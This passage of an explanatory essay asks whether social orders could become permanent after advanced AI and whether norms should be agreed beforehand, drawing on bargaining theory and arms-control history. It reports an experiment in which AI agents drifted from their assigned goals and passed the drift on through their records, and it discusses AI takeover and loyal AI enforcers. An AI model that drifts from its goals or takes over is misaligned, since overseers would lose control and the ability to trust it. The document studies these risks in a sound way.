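|---|---|---|
| Foreign attack | Spain's conquest of the Aztec empire | A world government |
| Death of leaders | Successions in the Soviet Union and China | Immortal rulers or AI systems that do not age |
| New technology | The printing press, which helped Protestantism spread | A point at which nothing major is left to invent |
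| Rebellion from within | Military coups | Loyal AI soldiers and police |

MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably but always comes to rest. If society has even a 0.1 per cent chance each year of entering a permanent state, it has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 1,000 years. This calculation assumes that permanent states are possible, which is the point in dispute.

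All the causes in the table would also have to disappear or become too weak to matter. An invention its founders had not foreseen might still bring down a world government with loyal AI, though Finnveden and colleagues argue that a sufficiently dominant institution would be too far ahead for any invention to rescue a weak opponent. They are less sure about cyberattacks, which might do more damage worldwide if power were highly centralised.

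### Would values stay fixed?

The case for permanence depends most heavily on AI systems keeping their goals, which researchers have so far tested only over short periods. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents manage a simulated investment fund. Their instructions were to maximise profit, while messages and news pressed them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal almost perfectly. The researchers then had newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Some continued the drift, and others seemed to recognise the correct goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

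Developers have released stronger models since, and a few dozen steps are very different from a million years. Still, the results expose a possible weakness in the plan to check working systems against a stored original. The original would not have drifted, but to judge a case it might have to read records left by systems that had, and such records misled several models in the experiment. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving several fresh copies different summaries of the case and comparing their answers. This would fail if every copy made the same mistake, and the researchers accept that they cannot rule out every source of drift. They also point out that failing to control AI's goals would not necessarily bring back ordinary politics, because AI systems with the wrong goals might take over.

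Human values could become harder to change without anyone planning it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. People adapt their values as circumstances change, while each assistant pulls its user back towards the values it has learned from that user's past. If circumstances change at a steady speed v, and we ignore random changes and differences between users, the model's equations imply that people's values trail behind by

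gap = (v ÷ w) × (1 + α ÷ λ).

Here w is how quickly people learn from their circumstances, α is the strength of the assistant's influence, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the user. If α is 0.2 and λ is 0.05, the gap is five times as large as it would be without the assistant. Users may not notice, because they trust an assistant that agrees with them.

In this simple case, values still change as fast as circumstances do, but with a delay. The gap between them grows without limit only if the assistant never updates. Tomašev and colleagues therefore favour assistants that adapt over time. They assume the level of AI influence in their model rather than measuring it, so the model can show how accidental lock-in might happen but not how likely it is.

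### Do the effects wash out?

Even if some arrangements last a very long time, later events might cancel out the effects of anything people do today. Those who hold this view often make an exception for extinction, because a civilisation that has ended cannot recover.

MacAskill replies that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of space at about one half. If both chances are one half, the region would stay empty in a quarter of cases. If the replacements were as good as human civilisation, preventing extinction would then be worth 75 per cent less than it first appears.

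He similarly argues that AI systems that displaced humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own, so anyone who thinks AI takeover would be bad for the far future is comparing one civilisation with another. They would then find it hard to insist that nobody can make such comparisons between human-run futures. This is a good reply to people who worry about AI takeover and dismiss every other long-run effect, but it is weaker support for the claim that the effects are predictable. A regime could last a million years without anyone today being able to tell whether it would be better than the alternative. Most people would be confident in judging a sadistic world dictator, but much less confident in choosing between two reasonable constitutions.

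MacAskill thinks the expected variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. He bases the figure on personal judgment rather than a model, and he is not confident that the events behind it will happen. If he is right, those other reasons would remove more than a sixth of the present variance.

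## Why might norms have to be agreed before lock-in?

Even if a social order could become permanent this century, people might do better to wait and make rules for it once they understand it. The case for agreeing on norms beforehand depends on four premises.

| Premise | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| An event that is very hard to reverse may come | Societies can correct bad rules later, so trial and error is good enough |
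| Norms already in place would affect how the event turns out | Negotiating them wastes effort and may give false reassurance |
| Agreement takes longer than the event allows, or becomes impossible once it starts | It is better to wait and negotiate with more knowledge |
| People now know enough to choose better than chance | An early norm is as likely to entrench a mistake as to prevent one |

If each premise has a 70 per cent chance of being true, provided the ones above it are, the chance that all four are true is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. That could be enough to justify acting, because the effort of negotiating is small compared with the harm of a permanent mistake. But the harm from a false premise depends on which one it is. If no irreversible event comes, diplomats will mostly have lost some time on a treaty about it. If people know too little to choose well, the treaty could itself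 do lasting harm.

People need to know little to rule out a permanent dictatorship, but detailed deals over future wealth require more knowledge and are therefore riskier. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay that favours some early deals, gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became very rich. The essay suggests capping what anyone can sign away early, for instance at 10 per cent of their claim on future resources.

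### Precedents, time lags and the veil of ignorance

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give three reasons why some agreements may have to be made before an event, even though governments can usually negotiate afterwards.

One reason to agree on norms before lock-in is that early rules set precedents. Governments are now negotiating over autonomous weapons, and the result could affect how many drones their armies build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant one, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged, so its successor might still be in force during an intelligence explosion. The strength of this reason depends on whether early norms have survived in the past once breaking them became profitable.

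Norms may also have to be agreed early because new institutions and treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up much as long as people still have to consent. Politicians serve terms of several years and companies can take months or years to replace a chief executive, so whoever is in charge when superintelligence arrives will probably have been chosen beforehand. AI researchers can influence companies today by refusing to work for reckless ones, but they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their work. They may already be losing this influence at Anthropic, where AI now does some of the research with only high-level supervision.

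The third reason is that parties can still choose rules behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who will later hold power. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling all of them. Once one of them has won, it loses that reason to share. Similarly, almost every American might now agree that no small group should be able to take over the government. As it becomes clearer who could take over, those people will have more reason to resist restrictions.

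The idea comes from the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Harsanyi argued that they would maximise total welfare, while Rawls thought they would protect the worst off. Governments are much less uncertain about their place, since they know their own wealth, allies and supply of chips. Forethought accepts that the analogy is imperfect, but argues that deals made under greater uncertainty should tend to be fairer.

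Drafting a treaty in advance can shorten the delay before governments respond, but it cannot restore their uncertainty about who will be ahead once everyone knows. If there is a deal that governments can make only before a takeoff, it is probably one about sharing power.

### How the room for a deal shrinks

Suppose two powers compete for a fixed stock of resources, and the winner will take everything. Each values a share s at √s, so a quarter of the resources is worth half as much to it as the whole. A party with chance p of winning therefore values the contest at

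p × √1 + (1 − p) × √0 = p.

A party that has probability p of winning all the resources, and gets utility √s from a share s, will accept any guaranteed share above p², because √s is then greater than p. If two parties' chances are 0.6 and 0.4, they require shares of 0.36 and 0.16, which leaves 0.48 of the resources to bargain over.

| Chances of winning | Shares the parties require | Left to bargain over |
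|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.36 and 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.64 and 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.9025 and 0.0025 | 0.095 |

Some deal remains possible until one side is certain to win, but it becomes increasingly unequal. The leader will refuse an even split once its chance of winning exceeds about 0.71, since 0.71² is just over a half.

Waiting for more information shrinks the room for a deal on average. Suppose the leader's chance is 0.8 today, and next year's news will move it to either 0.6 or 1 with equal probability. The room for a deal is 0.32 today, and next year it will be either 0.48 or zero, an average of 0.24. Forethought proves a similar result for two rational parties who share the same evidence. If the leader wants to hold out for better terms, the weaker party can offer it a larger share to settle early, and both gain.

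The more the parties dislike risk, the longer the window for agreement stays open. Forethought's own example assumes that the winner controls 10,000 units of resources, the loser keeps one, and each party's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what it has. At even odds, each would settle for a guaranteed 100 units, which leaves 98 per cent of the total to bargain over. When the leader's chance of winning reaches 0.95, 37 per cent is still left, almost four times as much as if satisfaction rose with the square root of resources. Nobody knows which of the two curves describes a government better.

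If resources have linear utility, so that twice as much is worth exactly twice as much, the surplus disappears. A guaranteed 20 per cent is then worth no more to a party than a 20 per cent chance of everything. A party with chance p of winning will demand a share of p, and if both parties have accurate beliefs, their demands add up to 1. The veil of ignorance therefore helps only if at least one party dislikes risk or the contest itself uses up resources.

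Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, shows why two sides can both gain from a deal when fighting would leave them with less to share. Suppose two parties are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of taking it all. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each of them, so both would be better off with any split that gives each more than $30, even if neither minds risk. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would also expose countries to very large losses. It could provoke a war, leave no one in control of the system, or give the people who control it so much power that the winning country stops being a democracy. If they are right, even a government that is indifferent to risk has a reason to bargain.

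Overconfidence can make a deal impossible. In the square-root example, if both sides put their own chance of winning at 0.8, each demands 0.64 of the resources. The demands total 1.28, which is more than there is to divide. A deal is still possible if the parties are only slightly overconfident. If each expects to win with a probability of 0.7, their demands total 0.98. So uncertainty about who will win allows a deal only if the parties recognise it.

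Rivals could correct such errors by comparing evidence, but Fearon points out that they have reasons to mislead each other. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia underestimated Japan's army. Russia would not have believed Japan if it had announced how good its forces were, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A country proving its lead in AI might similarly reveal how it gained that lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI negotiators could examine both sides' secrets, report only the terms of a deal and forget everything else.

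### Why would the winner keep its promise?

These calculations assume that the promise of a guaranteed share will be kept. A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit both sides but one of them will later have a reason to break it. Courts can often solve this problem for companies, but no court can force a great power to comply.

Take two states, A and B, dividing a prize that pays out equally over ten years. Each would have an even chance of winning a war today, and the war would cost each of them the equivalent of one year's payout. Fighting now is then worth

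0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 years' payout

to each. Both would prefer a binding agreement that gave each of them five. But if A will be strong enough next year to take whatever it likes, the most it can credibly offer B is the whole of this year's payout. One year is worth less than four, so B attacks. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows Fearon, who argues that a declining state starts such a war because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

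*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several kinds of war to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. An AI takeoff that put one country far ahead within months would be such a shift. If the weaker side didn't believe the stronger side's promises, it might attack data centres while it still could, and that could do more harm than a missed chance to share resources. Trust built through repeated dealings would help little, since a country that can eliminate its rival for good need not fear retaliation later.

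In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two main difficulties. A penalty that looks large today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. American intentions could also change if new leaders took office or existing ones became more ambitious once domination was possible.

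Sacrifices meant to show good intentions do little to solve this. An aggressive government would make them too, since it has even more to gain from avoiding an attack while it finishes building its AI. A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its word is more convincing. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. But the loss might still be too small to deter the United States, which might also be able to take the chips back by force.

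A stronger method would be to remove the ability to break the promise. Engineers might build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or AI systems that refuse to help subjugate another country. Patell and Guest warn that developers cannot yet make such refusals reliable. Rivals would have to verify how the known systems behave and that no secret ones exist. They would also need assurance that AI systems would not help build successors without the same limits.

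Another approach is to prevent anyone from winning outright. Forethought suggests that the two powers could agree to grow in proportion, each ready to retaliate if the other moves ahead. Each would then face a series of small temptations instead of one enormous one. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 similarly limited missile defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable to retaliation. But balanced growth works only if each side can see what the other is doing and no single breach is decisive. A sudden software breakthrough could undermine both conditions.

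Ordinary people may also benefit if several powers survive. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a superintelligent ruler would have to limit what it took from people if they could move to a rival's territory, which they could not do if there were only one such ruler.

Advanced AI could also enforce agreements. The United States and China might jointly build an AI-controlled military with orders to uphold their treaty. Human enforcers have been too easy to capture or influence for this to work, and Forethought hopes that jointly designed AI would be harder to tamper with. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cautions that the ability to make binding commitments also has harmful uses. A government could use it to make threats more credible. A treaty that nobody can break is also a form of lock-in, since the parties would be stuck with any mistakes in it.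 An expiry date would reduce that danger, but whichever side had grown stronger by then could demand better terms.

Partial solutions may still be valuable. Patell and Guest point out that rivals would be unsure whether AI can give any country such dominance, whether the United States would achieve it, and whether the United States would use it against them. Suppose a rival puts these chances at 50, 50 and 40 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones come true. Its overall chance of being crushed is then 10 per cent. Safeguards that halved the 40 per cent figure would reduce the overall chance to 5 per cent, which might be low enough to make war look like the worse option.

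Keeping the promise might also hurt the winner less than it seems. In the square-root example, a winner that hands over 20 per cent of everything loses only 1 − √0.8, or about 11 per cent, of its satisfaction. Concern for its reputation, or decency, might outweigh a loss of that size. The loss would be much larger if the loser could use its share to become a threat again, so a promise to share wealth may be easier to keep than a promise to share power.

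Governments could avoid having to bind a winner by agreeing that nobody will build superintelligence yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt until researchers have solved the critical alignment problems. Each party would still need assurance that the others had no secret projects. Katzke and Futerman think states could verify a ban because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That is doubtful in 2026, when frontier companies sell general-purpose models and use them to develop the next ones.

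### Could superintelligence solve these problems later?

One objection to setting norms early is that people should concentrate on alignment (making AI pursue the aims its designers intend) and leave everything else until later. The argument is that a badly misaligned superintelligence will take over, so no other norm will matter, while an aligned one can solve the remaining problems better than people can today.

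MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. Searching for new drugs by hand will have little lasting value if AI can soon do it much faster. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably arrive late in an intelligence explosion.

Leaving a problem to superintelligence works only if capable AI arrives before the problem does, and before the chance to solve it has passed. The people in charge must also have access to the AI and be willing to take its advice. Security and procurement rules already keep some officials from using the best models. Politicians often choose human advisers for loyalty, and they could choose AI advisers the same way. Someone also has to decide in advance whom the AI will serve. If it is told to obey both the constitution and the president, for example, its designers need to settle what it should do when the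 president gives an unconstitutional order.

Delay is particularly risky for norms against seizing power, because a group might use AI of only intermediate ability to take over a country and then control the more capable systems that followed. Similarly, a superintelligent adviser could design an excellent way for two countries to share power, but a country that already dominated the other would have little reason to ask for one.

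The technical parts of an agreement are easier to leave until later. Governments could settle the principle of a treaty now, since AI may eventually find ways to verify it without exposing secrets. They could also agree to postpone a decision that would be hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary ban on sending missions to settle other star systems, which would give people time to consult superintelligence first. A temporary ban requires much less knowledge than permanent rules, but governments would have to adopt it before the first mission left. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest agreeing in advance on what marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, so that everyone would have the same signal to begin planning.

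### The case that power will override early norms

Many students of war would expect a winner to ignore any norm that stood in its way. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that a rising state and a declining one may both want a guarantee of future restraint, but both know it will be worthless once the rising state dominates. On this view, early norms are cheap talk, meaning statements that are easy to make whatever the speaker intends and so aren't evidence of what the speaker will do.

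The usual penalties for breaking a promise would be weak in this case. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments could do little to a country that no longer needed them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause because it feared falling behind competitors. The chance to dominate the world would be a far stronger reason to break a promise.

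This argument is strong against relying on promises alone, but weaker against norms that change what people can do before anyone has won. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and chip production across several democracies to make it harder for one government to control them all. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power. Neither measure depends on the eventual winner's goodwill, though a determined government could try to reverse both.

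A norm can also help other countries act together. For instance, if a treaty clearly forbids any country from claiming the resources of space for itself, others are more likely to intervene while they still can. The treaty could then work even if its most powerful member never intended to keep it, provided the others notice the breach in time and are willing to risk intervening.

Early norms have a better chance of adoption if they leave the leading country ahead than if they require it to give up its lead. Sceptics can argue that a country expecting to win will refuse such limits altogether, and it would certainly have reason to refuse equality. In the square-root example, a leader with a 0.8 chance of winning rejects any deal that gives it less than 64 per cent of the resources. But it should accept a guaranteed 70 per cent, and its rival, who would otherwise have a one-in-five chance of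 getting anything, should accept the remaining 30 per cent.

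## Have norms set early shaped what came later?

Some early norms have restrained governments for decades, but most of these required governments to give up little. Much of the evidence on whether power overrides early norms comes from weapons treaties and scientists' rules, because many of these are at least fifty years old and have had time to fail.

The table compares six cases. The last column is a judgement about what would probably have happened otherwise, which nobody can check.

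| Norm | Timing | Time to agree | Did conduct change? | Without the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | After the first atomic bombs, before the Soviet one | Never agreed | No | The same arms race |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Before anyone put a nuclear weapon in orbit or landed on the Moon | 7 months | Perhaps a little | Few or no nuclear weapons in orbit |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Decades after the first programmes | 33 months | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme | The United States would still have stopped |
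| Asilomar, 1975 | Two or three years after the first experiments | 7 months | Yes | Patchier rules, probably no disaster |
| Blinding-laser ban, 1995 | As the first models came on sale | 20 months | Yes | Some armies would probably have bought them |
| Norm against nuclear use | After Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Never negotiated | Probably | Unclear, because fear of retaliation also discouraged use |

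### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a UN commission with a plan for controlling atomic energy. In the speech, which Williams (2005) quotes, he called the decision "a choice between the quick and the dead". The United States had bombed Hiroshima ten months earlier, so the parties already knew that it led in atomic weapons.

Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and no country could veto its own punishment for a breach. The Soviet Union would have to open its resources to a survey at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy all atomic bombs within three months and keep the veto. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American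 plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. One was the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its research and uranium first, when American ignorance of them was its only leverage. Inspections were another obstacle, because any thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed where to bomb the Soviet Union. Neither government much wanted a deal. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and many American officials wanted to keep theirs to defend Europe. By mid-1946, both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

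Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have changed the result. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two powers of roughly equal strength. The second possibility fits the argument for bargaining before anyone takes the lead. The physicist Niels Bohr had urged President Franklin Roosevelt in 1944 to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb existed, but the main effect was to make Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. An earlier offer might still have failed, since Stalin opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union.

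Many American officials also misjudged how long their lead would last. In September 1944 two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Many officials in 1946 still expected a much longer monopoly, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

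This is a single case, and Zaidi and Dafoe rely mostly on American records because historians know less about Soviet decisions. It shows that a government can propose a radical norm in earnest. The committee that drafted the original version, before Baruch hardened it, seems to have believed it would work. But the case is poor evidence that early norms fail, because nobody adopted this one.

### The Outer Space Treaty

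MacAskill and Moorhouse's main example of a lasting precedent is the Outer Space Treaty. It bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes, and forbids countries to claim them as territory. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted drafts in June 1966, opened the treaty for signature in January 1967 and brought it into force that October. They could move quickly because both had supported UN resolutions in 1963 that contained the treaty's main ideas.

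No country is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit since. But such a weapon would have been a poor substitute for a missile in a silo, because it would pass over its target only at certain times and would be hard to repair or guard. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, found that bans on extending war into new places, such as Antarctica and the Moon, have succeeded only where the rule was clear and weapons there had little military value.

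When a weapon did look useful, the Soviet Union found a way around the treaty's wording. From 1969 to 1983 it deployed a missile that could send a nuclear warhead into a partial orbit and bring it down before it completed a circuit. American officials accepted that this was legal. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which would clearly break the treaty if put in orbit. Russia denied the claim.

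The ban on territorial claims has also held, but until recently nobody could have profited from breaking it, and governments now disagree about whether it allows mining. They have therefore never had the kind of incentive to break the treaty that an intelligence explosion might create.

### Biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. Britain proposed a draft in July 1969, governments signed the convention in April 1972 and it came into force in March 1975. Several countries had been developing germ weapons since before or during the Second World War, so the norm came late for those, but it came early for genetically engineered weapons because scientists were only just learning to combine DNA from different organisms. The convention covers biological agents whatever their origin,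 so it still applied once scientists could do this.

The United States had already given up its germ weapons in November 1969, largely because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. Within two years it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, to hide much of the work, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

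The convention gave inspectors no right to visit a suspicious laboratory. Talks on adding inspections ran from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The convention still lacks an effective way to verify compliance (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026, *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*). Ken Alibek, a former senior Biopreparat official, later said that he and his colleagues had not believed the Americans had really ended their own weapons programme. Inspections might have corrected that mistake and exposed the Soviet programme.

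Scharre and Lamberth count the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons among the most successful arms agreements, despite some violators. That is fair if success means that few countries have used biological weapons in war or openly keep them. But the Biological Weapons Convention did not restrain the country with the largest programme, and the members that complied knew less about the danger than they thought.

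### The Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA

Scientists have also restricted their own research. In July 1974, about two years after researchers first joined DNA from different species, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that a few experiments should stay off limits but that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

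The US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976, just under two years after the letter. As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause, but researchers later breached the guidelines a few times. In 1977, for instance, researchers in San Francisco used a piece of carrier DNA before officials had certified it. Officials began relaxing the rules within about three years, as evidence grew that the experiments were safer than Berg's group had feared.

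Asilomar clearly changed what scientists did, but it probably did not prevent a catastrophe, since the feared danger turned out to be small. Without it, politicians might have imposed stricter or less consistent rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments at Harvard in 1976, and members of Congress proposed several bills the next year, but none passed. The meeting's agenda also excluded biological weapons, although Soviet scientists were soon using the same techniques to make them.

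Shaw and colleagues use the name for a new series of talks on AI and nuclear and biological weapons. More than 100 experts from governments, universities and AI companies met near the original site in April 2026. The organisers later published seven principles, including that humans must keep meaningful control over nuclear weapons use, and they plan a second meeting in April 2027. The 1975 recommendations had an advantage that these principles lack, because the National Institutes of Health paid for much of the research and could withdraw a laboratory's money if it broke the rules.

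### Lasers designed to blind

Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1986. Formal talks began in early 1994, and in October 1995 governments adopted a protocol banning lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The protocol is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which governments are also holding slow talks on autonomous weapons. By the time they adopted it, blinding lasers were close to deployment. A Chinese company was advertising a portable model, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser. The Pentagon cancelled the American weapon that October.

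No army is known to have made wide use of such lasers since, so of the six cases, this is the best evidence that an early norm changed what governments did. It is also clearer than usual what would have happened without the ban, because at least two countries had working products. But governments lost little by giving them up. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the ban still allows "dazzlers", which have a similar effect on the battlefield by blinding people temporarily. They also credit the ban's focus on what a weapon is for, since a limit on a laser's power or wavelength might have gone out of date as the technology changed.

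### The norm against nuclear use

The norm against using nuclear weapons developed after 1945, not through any agreement made that year. No country has used one in war since Nagasaki. By 1953 the norm was strong enough to annoy President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, who agreed at a meeting that year that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed.

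The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that moral revulsion has helped to restrain American presidents from using nuclear weapons, even against enemies that had none. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam without using them. Fear of retaliation is a rival explanation, since North Vietnam had Soviet and Chinese support, and the two are hard to separate. The public may be less committed to the taboo than Tannenwald's account suggests. In a survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, about 60 per cent of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to avoid the deaths of 20,000 American troops.

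Whatever its causes, this norm is a problem for the claim that rules must come first. People formed it after seeing what the weapon did, and it has outlasted many treaties. But others had a chance to develop it only because the first use of the bomb did not bring permanent control of the world. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not use that time to conquer its rivals.

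### What the treaty database shows

Six cases are easy to choose selectively, so a larger collection is useful. Researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden have built a database of arms control agreements going back to 1817. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes two releases, one in June 2024 and one in June 2025 that added more agreements. Its linked datasets record details such as what each agreement covers and how the parties check compliance.

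In April 2026 about 60 specialists and students spent two days analysing the data. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, written by one of the teams (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues), sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body checks compliance. At the second, countries report on themselves, and at the third, they can only raise concerns with one another. The lowest level has no oversight, and nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, about 50, belong there. That figure is a share of agreements, not of "regulated weapons" as stated in the team's heading, so an old treaty between two neighbours counts as much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

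Tefera and colleagues also found that countries made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. The totals depend on definitions. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements in more than 50 years, and only two major ones for other weapons since the Second World War. Tefera and colleagues include the strategic arms talks of the 1970s in the great age of independent inspection, although Scharre and Lamberth note that the two sides used their own satellites to verify those agreements.

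The database records what governments have been willing to sign, but it doesn't measure whether a treaty changed anyone's behaviour. An agreement with no inspectors may still hold, as the ban on blinding lasers has. The database also covers only agreements, so it excludes failed proposals such as Baruch's.

*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026), by another team from the same event, scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, using measures such as how much access inspectors get and whether inspections happen automatically. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons, with large exceptions.

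| Agreement | Verification score | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| START I (US and Soviet long-range weapons) | 59 | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (its successor) | 57 | Expired in 2026 |
| INF Treaty (medium-range missiles) | 54 | Ended in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 49 | Collapsed after the United States left in 2018 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 19 | In force, with serious violations |
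| Antarctic Treaty | 17 | In force |
| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | 14 | In force |

The four agreements with the highest scores have all ended, while the three with the lowest are still in force, but this does not mean that verification shortens a treaty's life. Governments insist on inspections when they are giving up something valuable, which they are also more likely to want back. A treaty can last for decades because it forbids something nobody wants to do. The scores also depend on weights the researchers chose. The Antarctic Treaty scores low even though it lets its main members inspect one another's bases.

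### How long treaties take

The official dates of well-known treaties show how long governments usually need. The months below are approximate, and informal discussion often began years before the formal talks.

| Treaty | Talks or drafts began | Text signed or adopted | In force | Months to agree | Months to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | June 1966 | January 1967 | October 1967 | 7 | 8 |
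| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 11 | 10 |
| Blinding-laser protocol | February 1994 | October 1995 | July 1998 | 20 | 33 |
| Nuclear test ban (all tests) | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force | 32 | – |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 33 | 35 |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 72 | 6 |
| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 109 | 40 |
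| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | about 150 | 51 |

Agreeing on a treaty text took a median of nearly three years, and bringing the treaty into force took a median of almost three more. The fastest, the Outer Space Treaty, took about 16 months from first drafts to legal force. A government with five months' warning of an AI takeoff could not complete any of these treaties from scratch.

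Negotiators might be able to finish an agreement quickly if it is already nearly complete. American, British and Soviet negotiators took ten days to agree the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and it came into force less than three months later. They had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the Cuban Missile Crisis had given their leaders a strong reason to settle. This supports Wilkinson and colleagues' advice to draft agreements before a crisis.

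Countries that sign a treaty are not bound by it until they ratify it, and some never do. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues (2026) used the Uppsala data to find the share of signatories that never ratified. For the Outer Space Treaty it was 27 per cent, but this matters little because the main space powers ratified within months. Neither stricter verification nor the number of parties explained why the share differed between treaties. The team suspects domestic politics. The US Senate can block a treaty if just over a third of voting senators oppose it, and in 1999 it rejected the ban on all nuclear tests.

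### Did the norms cause the restraint?

A norm that holds may have changed nothing. Suppose governments ban 100 weapons but want only 50 of them. The bans on the 50 unwanted weapons all hold, while only 10 of the other bans do. In total 60 bans hold, but only 10 of them made a difference. If historians remember every success but only half of the 40 failures, the record will show 60 successes out of 80, or 75 per cent.

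These numbers are invented, but the real record probably contains both kinds of error. *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, a dataset by the political scientist Sarah Kreps, helps correct for forgotten failures because it includes agreements that governments proposed after 1945 even if they never took effect. It still cannot show what would have happened without the agreements that did take effect.

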